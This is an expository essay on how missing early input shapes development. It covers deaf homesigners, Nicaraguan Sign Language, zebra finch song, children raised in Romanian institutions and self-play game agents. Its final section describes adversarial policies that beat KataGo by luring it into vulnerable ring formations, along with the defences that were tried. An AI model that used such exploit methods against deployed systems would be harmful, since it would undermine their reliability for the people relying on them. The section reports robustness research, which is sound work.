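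Homesigners provide clearer evidence about the effects of lacking language than Genie, a girl whom Los Angeles authorities discovered in 1970, when she was 13. Her father had kept her shut in a room for most of her life and punished her for making noise. She later learned many words but little grammar. Beatings, hunger and loneliness could have contributed to that, as well as the lack of language. The adult homesigners whom Gagne and Coppola tested in Nicaragua had families, friends and fairly ordinary social lives.

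Some homesigners get little attention. *From iconic handshapes to grammatical contrasts* describes a Nicaraguan boy whose relatives, apart from his grandmother, had little to do with him. Even in an affectionate family, a homesigner misses most of other people's explanations, arguments and stories. This makes the effects of lacking words and grammar hard to separate from those of lacking the information they carry.

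### Exact numbers above three

Spaepen, Coppola and colleagues (2011), in *Number without a language model*, tested four Nicaraguan homesigners in their twenties who had jobs and handled money. Three of the four beat chance on every money task, which included judging whether nine 10-unit coins were worth more than a 100-unit note. The homesigners also used their fingers to communicate numbers, though not always accurately. When retelling a cartoon with ten sheep, one of them held up nine fingers.

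The researchers then showed them cards with up to 30 objects, asked how many there were, and analysed the answers for sets of up to 20. With unlimited time, the homesigners were always right for one, two or three objects, but for larger sets they were right only 44 per cent of the time, though their wrong answers were close to the correct number. Four hearing Nicaraguans who had never gone to school and two deaf users of American Sign Language did much better, because they could count. When everyone saw the cards for only a second or two, too briefly to count, the homesigners scored 31 per cent and the hearing group 34 per cent. The homesigners could evidently estimate about as well as the hearing adults.

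The homesigners also had difficulty when they did not have to gesture a number, but only had to put out as many poker chips as the experimenter had, or return as many knocks on the fist as they had received. They were right 93 per cent of the time for numbers up to three, but only 33 per cent for larger ones. On the larger numbers, the hearing group scored 91 per cent and the deaf signers 94. The homesigners did best when the experimenter's chips stayed in view, but even then they got only 61 per cent of the larger sets right. They could have matched these sets perfectly by lining up one chip beside each of the experimenter's, but they matched fingers to the chips and then chips to their fingers, and tended to be off by one or two. None of them used fingers to keep track of the knocks, although fingers would have helped most in that task.

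The homesigners understood that a set has a definite size. In another test, the experimenter put some objects in a box and held up the matching number of fingers. The homesigners almost always repeated this gesture if the experimenter then stirred the objects or left them alone, but never if the experimenter removed one or doubled the number. They apparently lacked a reliable way to work out the new number. Counting words provide one, because each word means exactly one more than the last, and the final word in a count gives the size of the whole set. Spaepen and colleagues suggest that fingers are a poor substitute because people too easily take each finger to stand for a single object.

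Other research links exact number concepts to counting words. Pitt, Gibson and Piantadosi (2022), in *Exact Number Concepts Are Limited to the Verbal Count Range*, studied the Tsimane' of Bolivia, who differ in how high they can count. People could match sets exactly only within the range they could count, and approximated beyond it. Comparing people within one society avoids the large cultural differences between, for example, an Amazonian village and a city, although people who count higher may also have had more practice with numbers.

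Late exposure to a first language may affect how children represent even small numbers. *Delayed First Language Exposure Negatively Impacts Representation of Small Quantities* reports a deficit in deaf and hard-of-hearing children. A standard test of this ability is to put up to three objects in a box, secretly hold one back, and time how long the child searches for it. Adult homesigners are nearly perfect at matching one to three objects, which suggests either that children eventually catch up or that searching for a missing object is harder than matching.

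### Older and younger signers in Managua

In the late 1970s, deaf children in Managua began to meet in large numbers at school, and their gestures developed into Nicaraguan Sign Language. The first children learned a rudimentary form of the language, while those who arrived in the following decade learned a richer one. Both groups grew up deaf in the same city, so researchers could compare them to study the effects of learning the richer form.

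In *Evidence from an emerging sign language reveals that language supports spatial cognition*, Pyers, Shusterman and colleagues (2010) tested adults from both groups who had started signing before the age of six. According to National Geographic's *New Nicaraguan sign language shows how language affects thought*, an experimenter hid a token in a corner of a small room with one red wall, then blindfolded the participants and turned them round until they were disoriented. The room's shape narrows the choice to two diagonally opposite corners, because both have, for example, a long wall on the left. To choose between them, a person has to remember where the token was relative to the red wall. In a second test, the experimenter rotated a tabletop model of a room instead of the person.

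The younger group did better on both tests, although the older signers had more experience finding their way around. Signers who consistently marked left and right did better when disoriented, and those who consistently mentioned which object another was next to did better with the rotated model. This pattern makes it less likely that the younger group was just better at tests in general.

The older signers' errors are harder to explain, because they were spread evenly over the three wrong corners. Young children tend to choose the diagonally opposite corner, which suggests that they use the room's shape and ignore the red wall. If the signers' only problem had been that they could not express "left of the red wall", they should have made the same errors. They may have tried to reason out the answer and failed, since they took a long time and knew they were unsure.

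Karadöller, Sümer and colleagues (2022), in *Late sign language exposure does not modulate the relation between spatial language*, found no comparable effect in Turkey. Deaf children and adults described pictures of objects to the left or right of each other, then tried to recognise the pictures. Neither late exposure to sign language nor the way they described the pictures predicted how accurately they recognised them. However, recognising a picture is easier than finding a corner after being disoriented, and these late learners had joined a community whose language was already well developed.

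Pyers and Senghas (2009), *Language Promotes False-Belief Understanding*, also compared the two groups' understanding of false beliefs. Someone who understands false beliefs expects a person to look for a biscuit where that person last saw it, even if it is no longer there. The older signers rarely used signs such as "think" and "know" and generally failed a false-belief test that required little language. The younger signers used more of these signs and did better on the test.

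When Pyers and Senghas tested people again two years later, those whose language had developed had also improved at understanding false beliefs. The older signers were already adults, and more than two decades of watching people had not been enough for them to develop this ability. Any sensitive period for it must therefore be long or have a fairly weak effect. The new vocabulary may itself have helped, but people who learn signs for thoughts presumably also talk about thoughts more, and those conversations may have helped too.

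### Whether poor schooling explains the deficits

Homesigners seldom go to school, which might explain why they do badly on unfamiliar tests. Gagne and Coppola therefore also tested hearing adults with almost no schooling and signers from the first group in Managua, most of whom had spent about a decade in school.

In both tests, each participant first experienced a false belief. In one, the participant chose the best of three plates of cookies, then discovered that the four cookies on the fullest plate were fake. A second person then came in, and the participant could earn money by predicting which plate that person would choose. The correct prediction was the plate with the fake cookies. In the other test, a matchbox contained a key, and the participant had to predict that a newcomer would try to use the matchbox to light something.

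| Group | Average schooling | Passed cookie test | Passed matchbox test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homesigners | 0.5 years | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| First group of Managua signers | 10.5 years | 3 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Hearing adults | 0.4 years | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

The hearing adults had as little schooling as the homesigners but did better, and the signers with ten years of school did no better than the hearing adults. That counts against schooling as the main cause, but the groups are very small. If the seven people who passed the cookie test had been picked at random from the 18, they would have included none of the four homesigners about one time in nine. Gagne, Goico and colleagues (2018), in *False belief understanding requires language experience, but its precursor abilities do not*, reached the same conclusion from a larger sample.

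The hearing adults' failures also complicate the interpretation. They had spoken Spanish all their lives and surely knew that people can be mistaken, so the tests were probably difficult for some other reason, perhaps one related to schooling. That difficulty could have affected the homesigners too. But the homesigners did as well as the others when they had to work out what someone else could see, or remember what an undeveloped photograph would show after the scene had changed, so they evidently understood instructions of this general kind.

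The results of the number experiments are much clearer. In matching tasks with sets larger than three, unschooled hearing adults scored 91 per cent and homesigners scored 33 per cent. A hearing child who doesn't go to school can still learn to count from relatives at home.

Research on deaf children elsewhere mostly supports a role for language in understanding beliefs. *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* describes children who learned language late and were correspondingly late to understand false beliefs, even in tests that used very little language. But in a study of young adults described in *Deafness, Hearing Loss and the Development of Mental State Reasoning Skills*, the age at which deaf participants learned to sign did not predict their performance on more advanced tests, such as tests of understanding sarcasm. That study probably used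 written questions, so its results may partly reflect how well participants read.

### Learning a first language late

Grammar seems to depend heavily on early experience, unlike the understanding of false beliefs. Mayberry and Fischer asked people who were born deaf and had started signing between birth and age 18 to watch signed sentences and reproduce them. Those who had signed from birth were more accurate, and when they substituted a sign, they usually chose one with a related meaning. Late learners more often substituted a sign that looked similar, even if it made no sense in the sentence. Recognising the signs seems to have taken so much effort that they had less left for the meaning.

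Learning a first language late is harder than learning a second language at the same age. In 2002, Mayberry and colleagues compared two groups of deaf people who had learned American Sign Language at about the same late age. Those who had heard and spoken English before going deaf did much better than those who had little earlier experience of any language. An early first language therefore helps with learning a later one, even when one is spoken and the other signed.

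In *Restricted language access during childhood affects adult brain structure*, Cheng, Roth and colleagues (2023) scanned the brains of deaf adults who had first encountered sign language between birth and age 14. Restricted early language was associated with structural differences in frontal and temporal regions that process language, in both halves of the brain.

A lack of early sign language may also affect the connections between these regions. *Brain Morphological Modifications in Congenital and Acquired Auditory Deprivation* links it to changes in the arcuate fasciculus, a bundle of fibres that joins the frontal and temporal language areas. In 2019, Cheng, Mayberry and others reported such changes in three people who had almost no language as children. Deaf people who had signed from birth had connections much like those of hearing signers, so deafness alone doesn't explain the changes.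 But scans of adults cannot show whether the connections never developed normally or weakened later from lack of use.

### How children in Nicaragua made a language

Before the 1970s, deaf Nicaraguans had little contact with one another. A school in Managua started with 25 deaf pupils and grew quickly after 1979, and a vocational school for adolescents opened in 1980. Senghas and Coppola put the schools' combined total at more than 400 by 1983, while *The organization of verb meaning in Lengua de Señas Nicaragüense (LSN)* gives 251 for the main school. The teachers tried to teach Spanish and lip-reading, with little success, but let the children gesture on the buses and in the schoolyard. None of the children knew a deaf adult who signed. They pooled their homesigns and soon settled on common ones, and each year new children learned from those already there.

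The newcomers changed the signing they saw. In 2004, Senghas, Kita and Özyürek showed signers from three successive groups a cartoon in which a cat wobbles down a steep street after swallowing a bowling ball. According to Siegal's commentary on the experiment, the first group usually showed the wobble and the descent in a single hand movement, much as hearing Nicaraguans do when they gesture while speaking. Later groups more often used two signs in a row, one for how the cat moved and one for where it went. A signer with ten signs for ways of moving and ten for paths can combine them to describe 100 movements, and can also mention either part alone.

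Homesigners rarely do this. *Simultaneous structures in sign languages* reports that Turkish homesigners described about half of such events with a single combined gesture and about a third by showing only the path.

Senghas and Coppola also studied a change in how signers use space. A signer can make "see" and "pay" in front of the chest or direct both to the same side. In the developed form of the language, directing them to the same side means that one man was both seen and paid. The researchers asked 24 signers to retell a cartoon and counted how often they used a common location this way. People who had joined the community by 1983 did so 0.63 times per verb, and people who joined later did so 0.88 times. The two groups shifted their signs to one side for other reasons about equally often, so the later group had made an existing device more specific rather than just using it more.

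The increase came from people who had joined by the age of ten. Those who joined later in childhood or in their teens used space no more consistently than late starters in the first group, although they had entered the same larger, more experienced community as the younger joiners. Each combination of group and age included only about four people, so the exact figures are uncertain. The later group also signed faster, although they averaged eight years of experience and the first group averaged 14, so incomplete learning of the older version does not alone explain how their signing differed.

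When interpreting signs, members of the later group also took the use of the same location to mean that the signs referred to the same person, but members of the first group did not. The younger signers therefore learned this device from older signers who did not fully share it.

### Songs that recover over generations

Nobody could deliberately raise a community of children without language, but researchers have run a similar experiment with zebra finches. A young male normally learns his song by copying an adult male. If he grows up without hearing one, his song has an irregular rhythm and long, monotonous or stuttered notes. In *De novo establishment of wild-type song culture in the zebra finch*, Feher, Wang and colleagues (2009) used these isolated birds to tutor 13 unrelated young males, each alone with his tutor in a soundproof box. Some of the pupils then became tutors, and so on for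 up to five generations.

The pupils copied their tutors' notes but changed them in consistent ways. They reproduced notes shorter than about 230 milliseconds accurately and shortened longer ones. One pupil, for example, cut a note from 367 milliseconds to 243. If one note dominated the tutor's song, pupils used it less than the tutor did. These changes accumulated over three or four generations, until the songs were close to those of normal birds.

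A simple equation describes the process. Let *P* be a measure of some feature of the song, *n* the generation and *P\** the value at which the feature stops changing. On average,

*P*(*n* + 1) − *P\** = *c* × (*P*(*n*) − *P\**)

If *c* is 1, pupils copy faithfully and only random errors change the song. If *c* is 0.5, each generation halves the remaining difference, leaving a sixteenth after four generations. Feher and colleagues estimated *c* at 0.86, which would leave more than half after four generations. The average songs changed faster than that. On the study's main measure of the sound's fine structure, the first pupils closed about 60 per cent of the gap between isolated and normal birds. The estimate of *c* is imprecise and relies on a handful of tutors, which may explain the mismatch.

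By the later generations, that measure no longer differed significantly from normal song, although the comparison included only eight birds. Note length still differed significantly. The researchers also started a small colony with one isolated male and three females. The colony's songs changed in the same direction, and their rhythm improved more than in the one-to-one lessons, perhaps because the young birds borrowed sounds from their siblings and from females' calls as well.

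Zebra finches in ordinary colonies show some of the same flexibility. Tchernichovski, Eisenberg-Edidin and Jarvis (2021) studied 160 tutor-pupil pairs in *Balanced imitation sustains song culture in zebra finches* and found that pupils improvised more when their tutor's song had little variety.

### What a group can create for itself

Feher and colleagues compare their birds to the children in Managua. In both cases, learners alter what they receive, and the next learners learn from the altered version. The last finches in a line heard something close to normal song, although the first bird in the line had never heard any. Similarly, children who joined the school in the late 1980s saw a much richer language than the first pupils had seen.

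A homesigner also invents regular patterns, but no child grows up learning from them, so they usually develop no further. Time may also be a limit. Senghas and Coppola suggest that creating a full language takes longer than one person's sensitive period, but that successive groups of children can each continue the work during their own. This would explain why the first group in Managua improved on homesign but did not get as far as the next group. The first group also had fewer people to talk to, so the evidence doesn't rule out a single generation creating a full language.

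This is all consistent with the argument about the locked door. The finches' consistent changes probably came from inherited biases, which evolved in birds that did hear normal song. The children also had biases, and much of what they created did not need to match anything outside the group. A sign for "left" works as long as everyone uses it the same way. People can likewise invent counting words without any new information about the world, and then use them to work out that there are exactly nine sheep.

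But a group cannot recreate something arbitrary that it has lost. Among captive regent honeyeaters, an endangered Australian songbird, only two males from the wild still sang the traditional song of the Blue Mountains. The zoo's other birds might have developed a song typical of their species on their own, but they could not have worked out the local version. *Rescue of the traditional song culture of a critically endangered songbird* describes how conservationists tried to teach the Blue Mountains song to young birds. None learned it in the first year, but by the end of the project 42 per cent of the zoo's males sang it.

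## Children raised in Romanian institutions

Infants in Romania's state institutions often had nobody who responded to them, whereas most homesigners had relatives who did, even without a shared language. *Early childhood deprivation is associated with alterations in adult brain structure* (Mackes, Golm and colleagues, 2020) reports that under Nicolae Ceaușescu's regime, which fell in 1989, children lay in cots without toys, often malnourished and with minimal social contact. Many institutions elsewhere also have few caregivers, rigid schedules and long periods alone for children, according to *Normalization of EEG activity among previously institutionalized children placed into foster care*.

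If staff feed infants on a fixed schedule, crying doesn't bring food any sooner, and if no one is nearby, no one responds to a smile. Infants in these institutions had little opportunity to learn that their actions affect other people. They were also deprived in other ways, so the effect of this lack of response is hard to isolate.

### Names from a hat

Adopters may choose children who are already doing better than others in the institution, as two of the Bucharest researchers explain in AJP Audio's *Dr. Lucy King and Dr. Kathryn Humphreys* (2023). The Bucharest Early Intervention Project avoided this selection bias by assigning children at random. Starting in 2001, researchers screened 187 children in six institutions and excluded 51 with serious medical conditions. They then drew names from a hat to assign 68 children to foster care and 68 to "care as usual", which meant staying in the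 institution. The children were 6 to 31 months old at the first assessment, and those in the foster group moved at an average age of just under 23 months.

Ethicists have debated whether it was right to leave half the children in institutions. Bucharest had very little foster care at the time, so the researchers recruited 56 foster families and paid for their support. Romanian authorities made all later decisions about where children lived, and the researchers did not keep any child in an institution for the sake of the study. The government took over the foster homes when the children were four and a half.

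By age 18, all but 13 of the children assigned to care as usual had also moved to families. The trial therefore mostly compares earlier with later family care, and its results probably understate the harm of staying in an institution throughout childhood.

*A Comprehensive Multilevel Analysis of the Bucharest Early Intervention Project* pools 7,088 measurements taken between the ages of 30 months and 18 years. The table gives the average difference between the foster group and the care-as-usual group, in standard deviations:

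| Measure | Effect of foster care |
|---|---|
| IQ | +0.39 |
| Body size | +0.28 |
| Alpha activity in the brain | +0.06 (not significant) |
| Failure to seek or accept comfort | −0.61 |
| Overfriendliness with strangers | −0.35 |
| Anxiety and low mood | −0.22 |
| Inattention and hyperactivity | −0.05 (not significant) |

Alpha activity is a brain rhythm that normally makes up a growing share of total electrical activity as children mature. Caregivers gave most of the behaviour ratings, and foster parents may have rated the children in their care generously, but that cannot explain the difference in IQ.

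*Foster care leads to sustained cognitive gains following severe early deprivation* (Humphreys, King and colleagues, 2022) reports IQ at age 18. The foster group averaged about 73 and the care-as-usual group about 65. After adjustment the gap was 9 points, but this estimate is quite uncertain because only 95 people from the two groups took part. Young Romanians who had never lived in an institution averaged 95. Foster care therefore made up only part of the difference, although the comparison group may also have had better nutrition and care before birth.

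The foster programme aimed to improve relationships and did not specifically teach cognitive skills. Humphreys and colleagues estimate that children's security of attachment to their caregivers at 42 months accounted for 71 per cent of the programme's effect on IQ. This estimate is less certain than the effect itself because the researchers randomly assigned children to homes, but not to levels of attachment. Better food or schools could have improved both attachment and IQ.

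### How much earlier placement helped

Within the foster group, each month of delay in placement was associated with an IQ about 0.8 points lower at age 18, or roughly 10 points lower for a year's delay, though this result was only borderline significant. Children placed earlier also had more alpha activity, although the foster group as a whole did not differ significantly from the other group. In the pooled analysis of IQ, growth and alpha activity, the advantage of earlier placement shrank with age and was no longer significant at 16.

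The researchers did not randomise the age of placement, so the older children still in an institution may have been ones other families had passed over. All the foster children had also moved by 33 months, so the weak effect of placement age at age 16 does not mean that children can safely wait until they are five for a foster family.

Some brain measures suggest that foster care helps more when it begins before age two. Medical Xpress' *Early deprivation continues to affect brain development well into adolescence, researchers find* (2022) reports that parts of the cortex thinned more between ages 9 and 16 in the foster group, and faster in children assigned to foster care before 24 months than in those assigned later. The cortex normally thins in adolescence, so this is probably a sign of more typical development. This comparison cannot show whether the benefit drops suddenly at 24 months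 or declines gradually with age.

Foster care may also have harmed physical health in some ways. The newest follow-up, *Long-term cardiometabolic effects of early institutionalization and foster care*, examined participants at an average age of 22.6. People who had lived in institutions had poorer fat metabolism than those who had not. The foster group had a higher body mass index and larger waists than the care-as-usual group, perhaps partly because their growth had caught up so quickly.

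### Recognising a smile

IQ, body size and alpha activity measure general functioning. A low IQ score does not show which representations a child lacks, and a child could score badly because of poor attention. Tests with emotional faces are more specific because the child has to detect a particular expression and use it to answer.

In *Effects of early institutionalization on the development of emotion processing*, Moulson, Shutts and colleagues (2014) tested whether children aged 8 to 10 could recognise expressions and use them in social decisions. They raised the possibility that institutional care had left this ability relatively intact. One test used faces that ranged from neutral to intensely emotional. According to the review *Effects of Early Neglect Experience on Recognition and Processing of Facial Expressions*, children from institutions were less sensitive to happy faces, and at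 12 they still needed a more obvious smile than children raised in families did.

These children could therefore represent happiness in a face, but less precisely. This may be because they saw fewer smiles as infants, although poor attention could also make a faint smile harder to notice. *The effects of early institutionalization on emotional face processing* reports no significant difference between the groups in two early brain responses to faces at age 12. Unlike the monkeys raised by people in masks, the children had seen faces in the institutions, so this result doesn't show that face processing can develop without exposure to faces.

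Attachment is harder to classify. A child who never seeks comfort may have learned that nobody will come, which would be a representation of other people. But the trial's attachment scores come from caregivers' reports of behaviour, and the same behaviour could result from fear or from never having formed any expectation. Secure-base knowledge, a person's understanding of how someone in distress turns to a trusted person for help, is a more direct measure. *Caregiving Quality Across Development and Secure Base Knowledge among Adolescents* examines it in the trial's participants.

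*Early deprivation disruption of associative learning is a developmental pathway to depression* tested the children at about age 12 and links deprivation to poorer learning of associations, such as which choice brings a reward. One might expect this of children whose early actions had few consequences, but it is a general problem with acquiring representations rather than the absence of a particular one.

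Children who entered foster care early caught up in visual-spatial memory and new learning by age 16, according to a study summarised on the blog Guild of Scientific Troubadours. Problems with attention, planning and short-term visual memory persisted even in the foster group.

### Adoptees who left at different ages

The English and Romanian Adoptees study followed 52 adoptees born in Britain and 165 children whom British families adopted from Romania in the early 1990s. The Romanian children had spent up to 43 months in institutions. Most had entered soon after birth, and few left before the regime fell. The length of a child's stay therefore depended largely on the child's age at that time, so the healthiest children are less likely to have left first.

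*Child-to-adult neurodevelopmental and mental health trajectories after early life deprivation* (Sonuga-Barke, Kennedy and colleagues, 2017) reports results up to ages 22 to 25. Romanian children who had spent less than six months in an institution did about as well as the British adoptees. Those who had stayed longer had more autistic symptoms, inattention and overactivity, and overfriendliness with strangers, and these differences lasted into adulthood. They also developed more emotional problems as young adults, and 36 per cent were unemployed, compared with 14 per cent of the British group. But 15 of the 72 people followed into adulthood had none of the measured problems at any age.

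Children who stayed longer were also older when they left, so six months is not necessarily when a sensitive period begins or ends. The study can't separate the effect of the total amount of deprivation from the effect of its timing. That would require a group who entered at age two and stayed equally long, like the rats that entered spheres as adults.

Mackes and colleagues scanned 67 of the Romanian adoptees and 21 of the British ones as young adults. The Romanian group's brains were 8.6 per cent smaller on average, and each extra month in an institution was associated with a further reduction of about 0.27 per cent. Genes associated with brain size did not predict how long a child had stayed in an institution, though the researchers had genetic data for fewer than 50 people. People with smaller brains tended to have lower IQs and more inattention, but total brain volume does not indicate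 which representations are missing.

The adoptees seem to have recovered more intellectually than the children in Bucharest. Among those who had spent more than six months in institutions, the proportion with an IQ below 80 was high at age 6 but similar to the British group's by adulthood. But the Romanian adoptees whom Mackes and colleagues scanned averaged 11 points below the British ones, a difference that a cut-off can hide. The adoptive families were unusually stable and well-off, and only one adoption broke down. In Bucharest, 57 per cent of the foster group had left their original foster family by the last assessment, and those who had stayed did better as adolescents. Moving may have harmed the others, but children with more problems may also have been more likely to move.

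The newest study of the adoptees, *Childhood post-adoption experiences and the long-term trajectories of deprivation-specific neurodevelopmental problems* (Rodriguez-Perez, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026), links psychological treatment and special educational support in childhood to greater later improvement, after allowing for time in the institution. But the children with more autistic symptoms at 11 were also more likely to have had support. Their symptoms later decreased, while those of the other children increased slightly. Some of this change would happen without any support, because people with extreme scores on one test tend to score closer to average on the next.

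### Whether any adequate home will do

Some psychologists thought ordinary differences between homes mattered little. In 1983, Scarr and McCartney proposed that genes influence a child's experience in three ways. Biological parents supply surroundings that reflect genes they share with the child, other people respond to the child's inherited traits, and the child seeks out surroundings that suit those traits. For example, a child who likes music may have musical parents, get encouragement from a teacher and choose to join a choir.

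Scarr argued in a 1992 paper that differences between homes within the normal range have little effect on how children turn out. In her view, parents need only be good enough, because children will make their own use of what an ordinary home and neighbourhood offer. She excluded abusive and neglectful homes from this claim, so the Romanian results don't refute it.

Baumrind replied to Scarr in 1993 that a merely adequate home is not good enough, that differences in how parents raise children matter, and that telling parents otherwise could make them try less hard. Jackson questioned the evidence behind Scarr's theory and warned that it could discourage programmes that help African American children. The disagreement was more about older children than infants. The National Academies note that few people dispute that parents are important in the earliest years.

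It is hard to say which homes are adequate without waiting to see how the children turn out. If "adequate" just means that a home does no lasting harm, Scarr's claim is true by definition. Experiments with less extreme deprivation are more informative. Humphreys and colleagues cite the Carolina Abecedarian Project, which randomly assigned some high-risk infants living with their families to high-quality early education. At 21, this group had higher IQs and more education than the comparison group. This supports Jackson's concern about intervention but does not show that differences between comfortable homes matter much.

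### What a twin study cannot measure

Much of the evidence for Scarr's view came from twin and adoption studies. These studies divide the variation in a trait into parts due to genes, to the home that siblings share, and to everything else, which researchers call the nonshared environment (Turkheimer, 2000). Heritability is the share of the variation due to genes. It describes differences among the people studied, so it depends on how much their surroundings differ.

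Suppose test scores in ordinary families have a variance of 225, of which genes contribute 135, differences between homes 45 and everything else 45. Identical twins share all of their genes and their home, so their scores correlate at (135 + 45)/225, or 0.8. Fraternal twins share about half of the genetic variation, so their scores correlate at (67.5 + 45)/225, or 0.5. Doubling the difference between the two correlations gives a heritability of 0.6.

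Suppose that having a responsive caregiver raises a child's score by 20 points. Every twin in the study has one, so every score is 20 points higher and the differences between scores stay the same. The correlations are still 0.8 and 0.5. They would be the same if a caregiver added 50 points or none, so researchers cannot use them to estimate how much a caregiver adds.

If one pair in ten had grown up without a responsive caregiver, the variance would rise by 0.1 × 0.9 × 20², or 36, and heritability would fall to 135/261, or about 0.52. With half the pairs deprived, heritability would be about 0.42, although nobody's genes had changed. Ordinary adoption studies have the same limitation, because agencies try to place children only in good homes. The Romanian adoptees were informative because their early surroundings were far outside the usual range.

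Children's choices can also make heritability look higher. Suppose inherited tastes lead one child to read ten hours a week and another to read two, and each weekly hour adds a point to a test score. Their scores will differ by eight points, and a twin study will count this difference as genetic, although it depends on having books. In a ward without books, neither child reads, so the first loses ten points, the second loses two, and the difference disappears.

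The institutions restricted all three processes that Scarr and McCartney described. The children's biological parents were absent, staff seldom responded to them, and a child confined to a cot had almost nothing to choose from. An infant who had inherited a more sociable temperament might have attracted a little more attention from passing caregivers, but they still would not have had time to stay.

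## Game-playing agents trained only with copies of themselves

Unlike many infants in the Romanian institutions, an agent in self-play always has a partner that responds, but that partner shares the agent's habits. Self-play is enough for an agent to master chess, but it can leave it unable to coordinate with an unfamiliar partner in a cooperative game about cooking soup.

### Why self-play works for chess

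AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, started with random moves and knew only the rules of each game. Within 24 hours it was playing chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) at a superhuman level, according to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). The rules determine what every move does and who has won, so the program could generate all the evidence it needed by playing. Because its opponent was a copy of itself, the two improved at the same rate, and the games never became too easy or hopelessly hard. But the skill is specific to the game. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained this way on chess cannot play Go well.

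Self-play also suits these games because one player's gain is the other's loss. A perfect strategy guarantees a minimum result against any opponent, and an unfamiliar opponent's mistakes can only improve it. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) compares two small games. In the competitive game, an agent chooses a move that should earn 3 points and gets 7 when its opponent blunders. In the cooperative game, it chooses a move that should earn 8 points but gets 1, the worst possible outcome, when its partner makes a mistake.

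### Ten levers

Cooperation can fail even if neither partner makes a mistake. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes a game in which two players each choose one of ten levers without communicating. Nine levers have a reward of 1.0 and one has a reward of 0.9. If the players choose the same lever, both receive its reward. Otherwise they get nothing.

In this game, two players each choose a lever and earn its payoff only if they choose the same one. Nine levers pay 1.0 and one pays 0.9. An agent in self-play soon settles on one of the 1.0 levers, and its copy settles on the same one, so they earn the maximum. A second agent, trained separately, also settles on a 1.0 lever, but probably a different one. When separately trained agents are paired, they match about one time in nine and earn 0.11 on average. If both chose the 0.9 lever, they would always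 earn 0.9. That lever would be the better choice for them even if it paid only 0.12, because it is the only one both can tell apart from the others.

Hu and colleagues' method, other-play, trains an agent to find such choices. It maximises

E[ *J*(*π*, *φ*(*π*)) ]

where *π* is the agent's policy, *J* is the expected reward for a pair of policies, and *φ* is a random relabelling that leaves the game unchanged. In the lever game, *φ* shuffles the nine 1.0 levers for the partner. An agent that picks one of these now matches its partner only a ninth of the time, even though the partner is a copy. The shuffling can't move the 0.9 lever, because no other lever pays the same, so the agent learns to choose it.

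This works only if the partner reasons the same way. An other-play agent paired with an ordinary self-play agent would earn nothing, because the self-play agent never chooses the 0.9 lever. People might choose yet another lever, such as the one on the far left.

Similar private codes appear in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give one another hints. Carroll and colleagues mention agents that used the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card was playable, which no person would immediately understand. Hu and colleagues' other-play agents scored higher with separately trained partners than self-play agents did, and they also scored higher with people in preliminary tests.

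Researchers have begun to set such problems for language models. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) uses a tiny version of Hanabi with rewards altered to make several conventions equally good. Language models may coordinate more easily than the lever agents would, because models trained on similar text could favour the same arbitrary option.

### Cooking with people

Carroll and colleagues tested self-play agents with people in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it. Each delivery earns the pair 20 points, and a game lasts 400 time steps. The researchers trained separate agents for each of five kitchens.

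The self-play agents first played with a network trained to imitate recordings of people. They scored very well with their copies but far worse with this stand-in for a person, and struggled even to match an agent that simply imitated people. The stand-in was a weaker cook than the copies, but that explains only part of the drop, because an agent trained with the stand-in scored much higher alongside it.

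Sixty people then each played with one type of agent. An agent trained with a model of human play outscored the self-play agents in three kitchens and roughly matched the better of them in the other two. The overall advantage was statistically significant, but the analysis excluded games in which people mostly watched the agent or got in its way. With those games included, the advantage over agents trained with a single copy fell just short of significance.

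The agents' habits suggest why they coordinated poorly. In one kitchen with two pots, the self-play agent used only the top pot. It waited for its human partner to deliver soup from that pot while the person was filling the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, agents expected everyone to move in the same direction and kept colliding with people until the people gave way. People learned to work around such habits, but the stand-in could not, which may be why the gap was smaller with real people than with the stand-in.

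*PopGen* (2026) reports scores for a more extreme mismatch. With a partner that filled and started the pot but never served, a self-play agent served an average of 5.6 soups per game, while an agent trained with deliberately varied partners served 8.1. With a partner that served but never fetched onions, the self-play agent never put an onion in the pot, so the pair made no soup. The agent trained with varied partners put in about five onions per game.

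### Rings of stones in Go

A self-play agent can also have gaps in its knowledge of a competitive game. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an attacker against a fixed copy of KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The attacker won 97 per cent of games against a version of KataGo much stronger than the best human players, but the attacker itself lost to amateurs.

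The attacking program won by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then surrounding the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring. More search time helped only somewhat. When KataGo searched 10 million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer, it still lost 72 per cent of 50 games. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from the attacking program's games and used it to beat a top-ranked KataGo program more than 90 per cent of the time.

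Such rings are rare in ordinary games, and self-play gives KataGo little reason to explore them. If it wrongly evaluates a ring as safe, it has no reason to attack one. Its copy makes the same mistake, so self-play doesn't correct the error.

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started about one in 1,250 self-play games from a position where a ring attack was already under way, and they later increased the share. The original attacker soon stopped winning. It won none of 50 games against a 2023 version of KataGo that searched only 32 positions per move. But Wang and colleagues retrained the attacker, and it won again with a slightly different ring.

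Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence further and tried two others. In one, an attacker and a defender took turns training against each other for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, in case the problem came from the network's built-in focus on small areas of the board. The table shows how often attackers using rings won after training against each defence:

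| Defence | Positions searched per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4,096 | 97% |
| Ring positions added, May 2023 version | 4,096 | 47% |
| Ring positions added, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions added, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The percentages cannot be used to rank the defences, because the attackers had different amounts of training. Defended programs were generally harder to beat, and one new attacker won 81 per cent of games against the nine-round defender at 512 positions per move but only 4 per cent at 4,096. But none of the defences taught the program to handle rings in general. The new rings differed in size or in the stones inside them, which hardly matters to a human player.

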